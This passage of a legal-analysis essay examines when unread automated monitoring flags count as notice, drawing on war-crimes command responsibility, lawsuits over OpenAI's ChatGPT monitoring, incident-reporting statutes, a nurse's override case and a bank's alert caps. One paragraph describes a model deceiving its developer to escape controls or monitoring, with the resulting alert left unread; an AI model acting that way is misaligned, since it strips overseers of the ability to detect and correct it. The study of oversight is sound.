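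The appeal judges were worried about punishing people for an offence that international law had not clearly defined. In Bagilishema's case they said it was better not to describe this kind of responsibility as negligence. The trial judges in Tihomir Blaškić's case had held that a commander's ignorance is no defence if it results from negligence in his duties, but the Appeals Chamber corrected them in 2004.

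An unread report on the commander's system can count against her, but carelessly failing to ask for a report generally doesn't. This difference could discourage her from installing a monitor.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, largely closes this gap for military commanders. It covers commanders who knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" of the crimes. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, the court's Pre-Trial Chamber interpreted this as a duty to find out what the troops are doing, regardless of what information the commander already has. Under that standard, the camp commander would have to explain why her staff read only one flag in 20. She could also be at fault if she had no monitor and made no other effort to find out how the guards behaved.

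The Rome Statute makes it harder to convict civilian superiors. According to the Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator either knew or consciously disregarded information*, a civilian superior must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. One flag with a 1% chance of being real doesn't clearly indicate a crime, and it is hard to see how someone could consciously disregard a message they never opened. A summary of five confirmed cases comes much closer to a clear indication, at least that some guards have already committed crimes. Company managers are civilians, so this is probably the Rome Statute rule closest to their situation.

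Lawyers have long disagreed about whether leaders must know of crimes to be liable for failing to stop them. Lippman (2001), in *Humanitarian Law*, describes a 1919 commission whose proposal would have made German leaders liable for failing to stop war crimes, whatever they knew. Its American members objected that an official must have been aware of the crimes and able to prevent them. After the Second World War, the Tokyo tribunal accepted that officials could be responsible for crimes they would have known about but for "negligence or supineness".

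The sources still do not fully agree. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* states the general rule as "knew, or had reason to know", but also warns that a superior who fails to stay informed can be responsible.

### Reports that reached a headquarters

The post-war trials at Nuremberg are especially relevant to unread flags. In the Hostages case, an American tribunal tried German generals for crimes their troops committed in occupied countries, including the killing of civilians in reprisal for attacks. Some of the generals denied knowing what had happened. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges held that an army commander can't ordinarily deny knowledge of reports received at his headquarters, because his subordinates sent them there for his benefit. Failing to read them was a breach of duty that he could not use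 as a defence. A commanding general of occupied territory also had to demand further reports if the first were inadequate.

This is the strongest support in these cases for treating unread flags as notice. But the judges found that reports from subordinate units described a policy of terror and intimidation "almost without exception", so a general who opened a handful at random would have learned about the crimes. The camp commander could open ten flags at random and still have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. It was reasonable to presume that the generals knew what was in their reports, but it would be much less reasonable to presume that she knew what was in her flags.

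A flag also probably doesn't count as a report for the commander's benefit. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) summarised the rule as covering reports made "specially" for the commander. The monthly summary fits that description, but most flags don't, because the monitor sends them to the commander's staff, who are supposed to decide what she needs to see.

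The High Command case, another American trial at Nuremberg, offers some support for that view. The prosecution argued that a commander was responsible for any criminal order that passed through his headquarters on its way to other units. According to the commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), the judges thought this went too far, because staff often forwarded such orders as routine without telling the commander, and he was not in a position to screen them.

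But the judges were dealing with orders from above that bypassed the commander, not with warnings about his own troops. The camp commander's staff collect flags so that somebody can screen them. She can delegate the reading, but she still has to make sure the staff tell her about serious cases.

The tribunal did not excuse the generals for being overstretched either. Wilhelm List, one of the defendants in the Hostages case, had repeatedly asked for more troops, but his superiors refused and demanded harsher measures. The tribunal replied that if he did not have enough troops to control the territory lawfully, the occupying army could limit its operations or withdraw. By analogy, an army that can't supervise a camp of this size could hold fewer prisoners. The comparison is loose, because List had received reports of thousands of unlawful killings and did not claim to be too busy to find a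 single warning.

Scale can still affect the punishment. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Wilhelm von Leeb and Thirteen Others* (1949) reports that the High Command judges convicted von Leeb for his part in passing on and applying a criminal order. He received three years, the shortest sentence in the case. In mitigation, the judges mentioned that he was responsible for hundreds of thousands of soldiers over a vast area. They also mentioned that he had not supported the Nazis and that no criminal order bore his signature, so it isn't clear how much the size of his command mattered.

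### What the camp commander had reason to know

The table gives a likely answer under each standard, for the guard's message and for the summary of the five confirmed cases.

| Standard | Guard's unread message | Summary of confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Arguably available, but probably not alarming by itself | Probably enough to require an inquiry, even if she never read it |
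| Rome Statute, military commanders | Could count if a reasonable inquiry would have found it | Probably enough, and she may have had to request one if it did not exist |
| Rome Statute, civilian superiors | Not enough | Enough only if it clearly indicated the crimes and she consciously disregarded it |
| Hostages judgment | Probably not a report made specially for her | Not reading it is no defence |

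A prosecutor could make a good case that the message itself should count. The army chose to collect these messages to find mistreatment, and this one described the crime in advance. The tribunals don't require a strong risk, and they don't excuse a superior because she did not read what she had. If a guard had handed her the same message on paper, she would obviously have had to act. It would be strange if she could avoid responsibility because her monitor delivered it along with thousands of others.

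The defence could reply that the other messages changed what this one meant to her. She could not inquire into every flag, so a duty to do so would come close to the strict liability that the tribunals rejected. More information can also make decisions worse. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article on military decision-making, argues that extra information helps only up to a point, and that selecting what is relevant for a decision-maker may work better than presenting everything.

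The defence seems right about the individual message, unless something else made it stand out, such as earlier offences by the same guard. But this doesn't help the commander much, because she learned from the summary that her guards had mistreated at least five prisoners and probably many more. That gave her reason to know of a risk of similar crimes in the camp. The tribunals would not require her to know which prisoner would be next, though the five cases would have to suggest a risk of torture in particular.

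Her workload matters more when a court considers what she did about the risk. The law requires only necessary and reasonable measures, and the ICRC's guidance limits these to steps within the superior's power. Suppose she suspended the five guards, had her staff read every flag from their block first, and put an officer in the room during questioning. If a guard elsewhere in the camp then tortured a prisoner, she would have a strong defence even though his message was on her system. If she had done nothing, proving that nobody could have found the message in time would not help her much, because she could have taken all those steps without finding it.

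### Command responsibility and AI

Most of the legal debate about AI and command responsibility concerns weapons and targeting, and much less concerns floods of warnings. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, argue that commanders should answer for AI systems under their control, even highly autonomous ones, as "digital subordinates". Buchan and Tsagourias, in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, consider how the doctrine applies to cyber weapons that act on their own.

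*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers the argument that a commander who knows what an autonomous system can do should have known what it would do. It concludes that the ICTY's case law doesn't support this argument, because the court required information that gave notice of offences. The Rome Statute's wider test leaves the argument open. For monitors, this suggests that knowing a system could fail is different from having a warning that it is failing.

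The Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* gives an example of such a warning. A human pilot and an armed AI system have each mistakenly attacked a school. The commander knows this but sends both on further missions, where they keep hitting the wrong buildings. The commander's responsibility depends on whether the later violations were reasonably foreseeable. The earlier mistakes are much stronger evidence than an unread flag because they are confirmed. They also resemble the past offences in the tribunals' cases.

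Better technology may also raise expectations. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue that the "should have known" standard will have to change for AI-enabled systems. They explain that it now requires commanders to stay aware of what their subordinates are doing so that they can spot signs of violations. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, commanders must already answer for target recommendations from AI systems they did not build. Similarly, the camp commander may not understand why her monitor flags one message and not another.

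AI systems also leave much better records. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that they can keep detailed accounts of the information considered and the options rejected, and that this evidence can help hold a commander responsible. In the tribunals' cases, prosecutors often had to infer from circumstances what a superior had known, and that inference had to be the only reasonable one. In the camp, a prosecutor could use the log to prove exactly when the guard's message arrived. It would then be easy to show that the message was available, and a court's decision would depend much more on whether it was alarming.

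### Where the comparison with companies fails

Command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates. A company that runs a chat model doesn't have a commander's authority over its users. It can close an account or call the police, but it can't order users to behave, discipline them or put them on trial. So the product manager in the invented chat company is not the arsonist's superior, even if the company could have prevented the fire.

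A company has far more control over its own AI agents, since it can stop, retrain or delete them. But the tribunals required a crime for which the subordinate was criminally responsible, and current law does not hold software criminally responsible. Applying the doctrine to Scharf and Bazzy's "digital subordinates" would therefore extend it considerably.

The reasoning about past offences doesn't fully apply here either. Soldiers who go unpunished may conclude that their commander approves. A user usually doesn't know that a monitor flagged a conversation, let alone that nobody read it, so the company's silence is less likely to encourage further violations. It can still do so if a user repeatedly breaks the rules and notices that the account stays open.

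The penalties are different too. A commander can go to prison, so the tribunals have good reason to require more than carelessness. A regulator that fines a company, or a court that orders it to pay damages, can reasonably require less. The ICO found Capita at fault for months of slow responses that began before the attack, and did not have to show that any manager knew of a particular alert. The ICTY might have treated the same failure as a matter for discipline. An overseer who would escape conviction as a commander could therefore still be negligent.

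The judges also developed their test for warnings that people had chosen to give. A detainee who complained to Krnojelac took a risk by speaking, and an officer who reported a killing had usually judged it serious enough to mention. Lowering a monitor's threshold can produce another thousand flags with almost no effort. But a commander rarely knew how often such complaints or reports were true, whereas an overseer can measure a monitor's precision by checking a sample of its flags. The tribunals' judgments provide no rule for a warning known to have a 1% chance of being right.

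## When an AI company's own flags count as notice

Three disputes over OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT may lead courts to decide what a company must do about warnings from its own software. In each, the software flagged a user, and someone later died or received death threats. The law firm Edelson PC represents plaintiffs in all three, so many details come from one side's lawyers. By early December 2026, no reported ruling had decided whether a flag gave OpenAI notice.

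### Tumbler Ridge: a flag that people read

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI admits most of what happened in between in a letter its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

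The company has since loosened that threshold to allow for the possibility that a user is close to violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. This is a significant admission, but it doesn't prove that the original decision was unreasonable, because OpenAI wrote the letter knowing what the user later did.

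The timing of the change could matter more. According to O'Leary, OpenAI began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before the letter, which suggests it was reconsidering the threshold before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force when the shooting happened, OpenAI had a closed file that met them. The letter doesn't mention rereading old cases. Rechecking accounts already banned for violence would have been much less work than reading every flag, so the plaintiffs could reasonably ask why nobody did it.

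Van Rootselaar also opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not flag this account, so reviewers had nothing to read. OpenAI discovered the account only after the authorities had released her name.

The two sides disagree about how OpenAI decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's government also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

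The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't have direct knowledge of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

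That recommendation, if it existed, would be important evidence. A manager who overrules trained investigators after they call a threat credible knows of the risk, and a court could consider whether the decision was reckless. If the investigators were divided and applied the threshold in good faith, the judgment was a difficult one, and the case is about whether the threshold was reasonable.

### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

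The courts may never reach that question. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reported that OpenAI argued in September that the cases belonged in British Columbia. OpenAI has also asked the California court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to tell the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California courts have recognised that duty since *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which a patient killed a woman after telling his therapist that he intended to.

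The comparison is difficult for the plaintiffs because ChatGPT's users are not OpenAI's patients, and someone planning a school shooting may not name a victim. But the plaintiffs may not need a special duty if OpenAI's own conduct added to the danger. The judge in the Target case let the banks' claim proceed on that basis. Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, makes a similar argument in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), saying the chatbot "is helping plan murders".

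OpenAI says the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support OpenAI's defence of the chatbot's behaviour, but they could weaken its position on notice. A user refused 1,800 times is probably unusual, and OpenAI had the records. The figures don't show whether anyone counted the refusals before the shooting.

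In a separate case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the flagged conversations and considered calling the police.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats entirely secret, but her order did not decide what OpenAI knew or whether it had a duty to warn. More evidence may come from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. OpenAI is contesting that demand, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

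### Raine: flags that accumulated

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 with confidence above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

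These percentages measure how likely a message is to contain self-harm content, not how likely the writer is to attempt suicide. Messages from a student writing an essay about a suicide in a novel could also receive high percentages. But hundreds of increasingly frequent flags on one teenager's account are much harder to explain this way than the same number spread across many users.

Hours before his death, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of a noose, which the monitor allegedly scored at 0% for self-harm. A reviewer who read only the highest-scoring items would have missed the photograph, but an alert about the whole account would have given the reviewer months of earlier messages to consider.

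Perhaps no reviewer had the job of reading these flags. In a post from later in 2025, described by Gizmodo, OpenAI said it sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could call the police. For self-harm, it said it trained ChatGPT to acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest sources of help. If OpenAI was already using this arrangement in April, it had chosen to let the model respond to Adam by itself, and his flags were not waiting in an overloaded queue.

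His parents also allege that analysing whole conversations, which OpenAI could have done, "would have revealed" clear warning signs. A court should treat this differently from the flags, which OpenAI held and which could therefore give it reason to know of the danger. An analysis that nobody ran could support a claim that OpenAI should have known, but it was not a warning the company had received. At trial, the parents would also have to show that the monitor produced the scores at the time, rather than someone calculating them later for the lawsuit.

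OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says that he had had suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). A court could accept this defence without deciding what the flags meant.

### Doe: a flag that OpenAI reversed

A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April, quotes emails between him and OpenAI that he had blind-copied to her. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told him it was deactivating his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the decision the same day after what it described as a careful review. The next day it restored his access and told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account.

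Doe alleges that an automated system flagged the account and a member of the safety team later decided that the flag was a mistake. The emails confirm the reversal but don't show who made it or why. Doe has not seen the chats. Her lawyers claim that the restored account contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion". Their evidence is a screenshot that the man sent her around 25 September, nearly four weeks after the reversal, so the conversation may not have existed when the reviewer looked.

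The reviewer may have been right that the man was not making weapons. He was obsessed with breathing and believed that pregnant women with sleep apnoea were suffocating their babies, so a monitor could conceivably have mistaken his material on asphyxiation for something about chemical weapons. But even if the flag was wrong about weapons, a careful reviewer who followed it could have found a different danger. If the account already contained the signs of delusion and fixation that Doe describes, the reviewer could have concluded that he was not planning a mass attack and still escalated the case.

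OpenAI later received much clearer warnings from people. The man sent its trust and safety team several disordered emails, one linking to a ChatGPT-generated report that scored Doe by name. On 13 November Doe wrote to the same team, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she never heard from the company again. The man went on to threaten her, and police arrested him in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial.

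Doe's email is better evidence of notice than the August flag. She wrote to an address that OpenAI provided for such reports, named the person and described the harm. The kind of harm a warning described was important in the tribunals' cases on command responsibility, and OpenAI could learn from her email, but not from a flag about weapons of mass destruction, that a user was stalking his former girlfriend. Anyone who then checked his account history could have found the earlier flag and had more reason to take her seriously.

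### What volume can excuse

The three disputes involve different failures, and a large number of flags is a better excuse for some than for others.

| Dispute | What happened to the flag | Allegation or admission | Could volume excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | People read it and judged the danger too low to tell police | OpenAI admits this | Not for missing the flag, because staff read it |
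| Raine | Flags accumulated on one account without effective action | Adam's parents allege this | Possibly, if many accounts looked similar |
| Doe | Someone treated it as a mistake and restored the account | OpenAI's emails show the reversal; Doe alleges that a person made it | Perhaps for a hasty review, but hardly for ignoring her email |

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the volume of flags could still help explain OpenAI's threshold for calling the police. If thousands of users describe shootings in similar terms and almost none attack anyone, a company has a reason to require more evidence before it reports one. OpenAI would need to show how many such cases it had reviewed and what those users went on to do. It may not know what they did, because it rarely hears about users after it bans them.

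In Raine, the strength of the excuse depends on how many accounts had a record like Adam's. O'Leary wrote that ChatGPT must be safe for hundreds of millions of users. Suppose ChatGPT had 500 million users, and one in 10,000 received more than 20 self-harm flags a week. Checking those 50,000 accounts at ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours a week, or more than 200 full-time employees. If only one user in a million had such a record, two or three people could check them all. OpenAI should be able to calculate the real number from its logs, so a court would not have to guess whether reviewing them was impossible.

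In Doe, volume is a weak excuse even for the reversal. OpenAI warned the man that a high volume of requests might delay his appeal, but it decided the appeal within a day and reversed that decision a day later, so a person or process had time to consider the account at least twice. A rushed reviewer might still misjudge a long and confusing set of chats. But OpenAI had acknowledged Doe's email and called it serious, so it can't easily claim that it lost the email among false alarms.

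OpenAI's later description of its process would make the excuse harder to use in future. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations by looking at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time. They can escalate a case, or dismiss or deprioritise it as low risk. A company that publicly describes such a system gives a court reason to hold it to that description, much as the ICO considered Capita's own response targets. However, the post dates from April 2026, so it is poor evidence of what staff did in 2025.

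### The costs of telling the police more

An AI company has to decide whom to report to the police before it knows who will hurt someone, even if the right decision seems obvious after a killing. A lower threshold for reporting also applies to people who will never hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI's investigators find 1,000 worrying accounts that fall just short of the threshold, and ten of those users are planning attacks. If the company refers them all, the police will investigate 990 people who are not. Some of those people will be writing fiction or describing unwanted violent thoughts, and an unexpected visit from armed officers could be frightening or dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

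That might still be worthwhile to prevent ten school shootings. The argument is weaker if the police can do little with the information. A chat that describes violence may not justify an arrest or a search, and eight months passed between Van Rootselaar's ban and her attack. A report in June 2025 might have led the police to intervene, but that might not have prevented the shooting.

Referrals also reduce users' privacy. People tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else, and some may stop asking for help if they expect the company to pass their messages to the police. But privacy law need not prevent a report in a real emergency. The US Stored Communications Act, which restricts when providers may disclose users' messages, allows disclosure to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI cited this law when it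 tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company did not publish a figure for any earlier quarter, so readers can't tell how much the looser criteria increased referrals. It also gave no breakdown by outcome, so they can't judge the threshold, which may still be too high if police found a real danger in half of the cases, or already too low if they found one in only 2 of 200. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data on the second half of 2026.

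OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation material in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter as its referrals to law enforcement. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and the material is itself evidence of a crime. A violent conversation, by contrast, is often legal, and its meaning depends on what the user intends.

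Still, the comparison shows how much work a broad reporting duty could create. If OpenAI referred violent conversations at the same rate, and officers spent five hours on each, the police would need about 600 full-time staff for one company's reports. Most of the reports would probably be false alarms. The backlog of unresolved flags would move from OpenAI to the police, and after an attack people would ask why officers had not acted on a report they received months earlier.

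Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues that companies should not set their own reporting thresholds in private. Canadian law requires banks to report suspected money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when patients pose a serious threat, but Giansante found no comparable duty for AI companies. An advantage of a statutory threshold is that the public could debate it before a disaster. The statute would also need to protect companies that reasonably decide not to report. Otherwise, fear of liability might lead them to refer every doubtful case, just as it has led makers of medical software to keep useless alerts.

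A company can respond to a flag without calling the police. OpenAI says it is working to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence, and that it may pause accounts when this happens repeatedly. It already notifies parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. These measures do less harm than a police call when a flag is false, so weaker evidence can justify them.

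### When a reporting law starts the clock

Incident-reporting laws often give an organisation a fixed number of hours or days to tell a regulator about a problem, so they have to define when the organisation becomes aware of it. That definition matters to an organisation with thousands of unread flags because it can determine whether the time limit has already started.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, an organisation becomes aware when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It can investigate briefly after the first sign of trouble before the 72 hours begin. An unread alert does not normally provide that certainty. By this standard,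 Capita's 58-hour delay in responding to its alert would probably not have counted towards the 72 hours.

But an organisation can't safely postpone awareness by leaving alerts unopened. Under the guidelines, it should have measures for detecting breaches and should investigate promptly. If it lets alerts pile up, it may still be at fault for poor security, even if it reports on time once somebody reads them. The ICO fined Capita for poor security under the British version of the same law.

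The reporting duty in the EU's AI Act applies to harm that has already happened. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident, meaning one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health, or certain other grave harms. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is ten days.

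This reporting duty does not cover most uses of a general chatbot, although developers of the most powerful general models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. If a similar rule had applied to Adam Raine's case, the 377 flags would not have started the reporting period, because he was still alive when they were raised. They would have become relevant after his death, when OpenAI would have had to decide whether ChatGPT had probably contributed to it.

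California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual injury or a catastrophe, which the law associates with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall below those thresholds.

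One kind of incident under the Californian law requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A monitor like the one OpenAI uses on its own coding agents might record such an incident in an alert that nobody opens. The unread alert probably doesn't start the 15-day reporting period, because in ordinary English a company hasn't discovered something that none of its staff has seen.

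New York's legislature chose broader wording when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it had occurred. This is close to the idea of reason to know, because the developer can't wait until it is certain. But the 72 hours still start only when the developer learns the facts, and it is hard to say that a developer has learned them from an alert nobody has read. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, her office described the 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which would be a later starting point.

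An unread flag therefore probably doesn't start the clock under any of these laws. Once a person has read a flag, the clock can start before they are certain, at least under the GDPR guidelines and New York's original wording. If the person dismisses the flag by mistake, as Doe alleges, a regulator would have to ask whether the information was already enough for reasonable certainty or belief.

It is less clear whether a flag counts as notice when only software has reviewed it. AI companies increasingly use one model to flag a transcript and another to investigate it, summarise it and rate its severity. If the second model correctly identifies a serious incident but no employee opens its summary, a regulator could argue that the company has learned of the incident. The model was doing work that a human investigator would otherwise have done, and the company could hardly claim ignorance if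 a human investigator had written the same summary. The company could reply that the model writes many such summaries and most of them are wrong. The strength of that reply would depend on how often the model's earlier summaries had turned out to be right.

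## Who answers for the threshold and the staffing

People who never see a flag, such as the monitor's builder and the manager who sets its threshold and hires the reviewers, largely determine whether the flag is right and how long it waits for a reader. American authorities have punished both a nurse who overrode a medicine cabinet's safeguards and a bank executive whose employer limited its alerts to suit the size of its staff.

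### A nurse and a medicine cabinet

In December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, was due for a scan, and a doctor ordered a sedative called Versed to calm her. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, went to get it from an electronic drug-dispensing cabinet. She typed "VE", not realising that she needed to search for the generic name, midazolam, and Versed didn't come up. She then used an override, which unlocked many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time vecuronium came up, a drug that paralyses the muscles. Vaught injected Murphey with it and left, and Murphey died.

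Prosecutors called the override reckless and based a charge of reckless homicide partly on it, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. But overrides seem to have been routine. Vaught had told the state nursing board that nurses couldn't get a bag of fluids without one. Court TV's *Former nurse guilty of homicide in medication error death* (2022) reports that a nurse educator from her unit testified that colleagues commonly used overrides at the time. But the hospital's medication safety officer said the technical problems with the cabinets had ended weeks before Murphey's death. If so, nurses may have kept using overrides out of habit.

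In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect (KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022)). Her lawyer had argued that she could not recklessly disregard a risk if she honestly believed she had the right drug. The verdict fits that argument, since only recklessness requires awareness of the risk. It doesn't show whether the jurors thought the override was negligent in itself. The judge gave Vaught three years' probation, after which the court will expunge the conviction, but she had already lost her nursing licence.

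Vanderbilt received no punishment. A state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but a department lawyer had said the department could discipline it only for gross negligence. Vanderbilt listed drugs like vecuronium as high-risk medicines but, according to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, had no specific precautions to stop a nurse from removing one by override.

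### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Htin applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Social workers who use predictive software can be in a similar position. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, or for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

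Vaught's case partly fits this description. The two largest makers of medicine cabinets have since updated their machines, and one change requires users to type more than two letters of a drug's name, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death*. A third letter is enough to distinguish Versed from vecuronium. Htin cites the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. On this principle, the builder bears considerable responsibility, because an extra keystroke takes almost no effort and protects the patients of every nurse who uses the machine.

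But reviewers usually keep some control, and so did Vaught. An expert witness for the prosecution testified that she did not read the name on the vial, missed a red warning on its top, and did not stay to check how Murphey reacted. Vecuronium is also a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. Vaught admitted to the nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted". Routine overrides can explain why she used one without concern, but not why she didn't read the label. Similarly, hours of watching a car that mostly drives itself can explain a driver's wandering attention better than a decision to stream a show.

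As with missed flags, comparing the nurse with careful colleagues helps to divide the blame. Many nurses on the unit would probably have used the override, so the blame for that belongs mainly to the hospital. Far fewer would have injected a drug without reading its name, so the nurse bears more of the blame for that.

Punishing the person at the cabinet affects how others behave. One nurse told reporters that because of the trial she would no longer override a cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait (KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*). That might prevent some mix-ups, but it could also delay urgent treatment. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* argues that the threat of punishment does nothing to prevent mistakes and makes staff hide them. In 2024 Kentucky responded to the case with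 a law that gives health workers immunity for mistakes on the job, but such a law doesn't by itself give a hospital any reason to fix its cabinets.

### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

American banks must watch for possible money laundering and file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank set its monitor to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014. The bank ran 22 detection rules and capped the six that raised the most alerts.

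With a cap, unlike an ordinary threshold, the score a transaction needs to raise an alert can change with the number of other suspicious transactions that month. The monitor therefore became less sensitive in months with more suspicious transactions, and a transfer that would normally have raised an alert might not.

The bank chose the caps to fit its staff. It had only 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts worked depended increasingly on "staffing levels" and called this "a risk item". In a December 2009 memo, the officer in charge of preventing money laundering warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and projected 47% more alerts and 123% more inquiries from law enforcement. As at Capita, people in charge knew the team was too small.

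From 2007 the bank tested its limits by having investigators examine a sample of transactions that fell just below them, as if those transactions had raised alerts. In November 2011 staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of these transactions had led to a suspicious activity report.

Just below U.S. Bank's limits, investigators needed to read only two transactions for each extra report. In the earlier example of a million agent sessions, moving from the middle threshold to the low one meant reading about 900 more flags for each extra violation. The 50% applies only to transactions near the limits, and a report records a suspicion, not a proven crime. Even so, it is hard to defend a limit that keeps investigators from seeing transactions with an even chance of being reportable.

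Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they showed it was failing to deal with a continuing problem.

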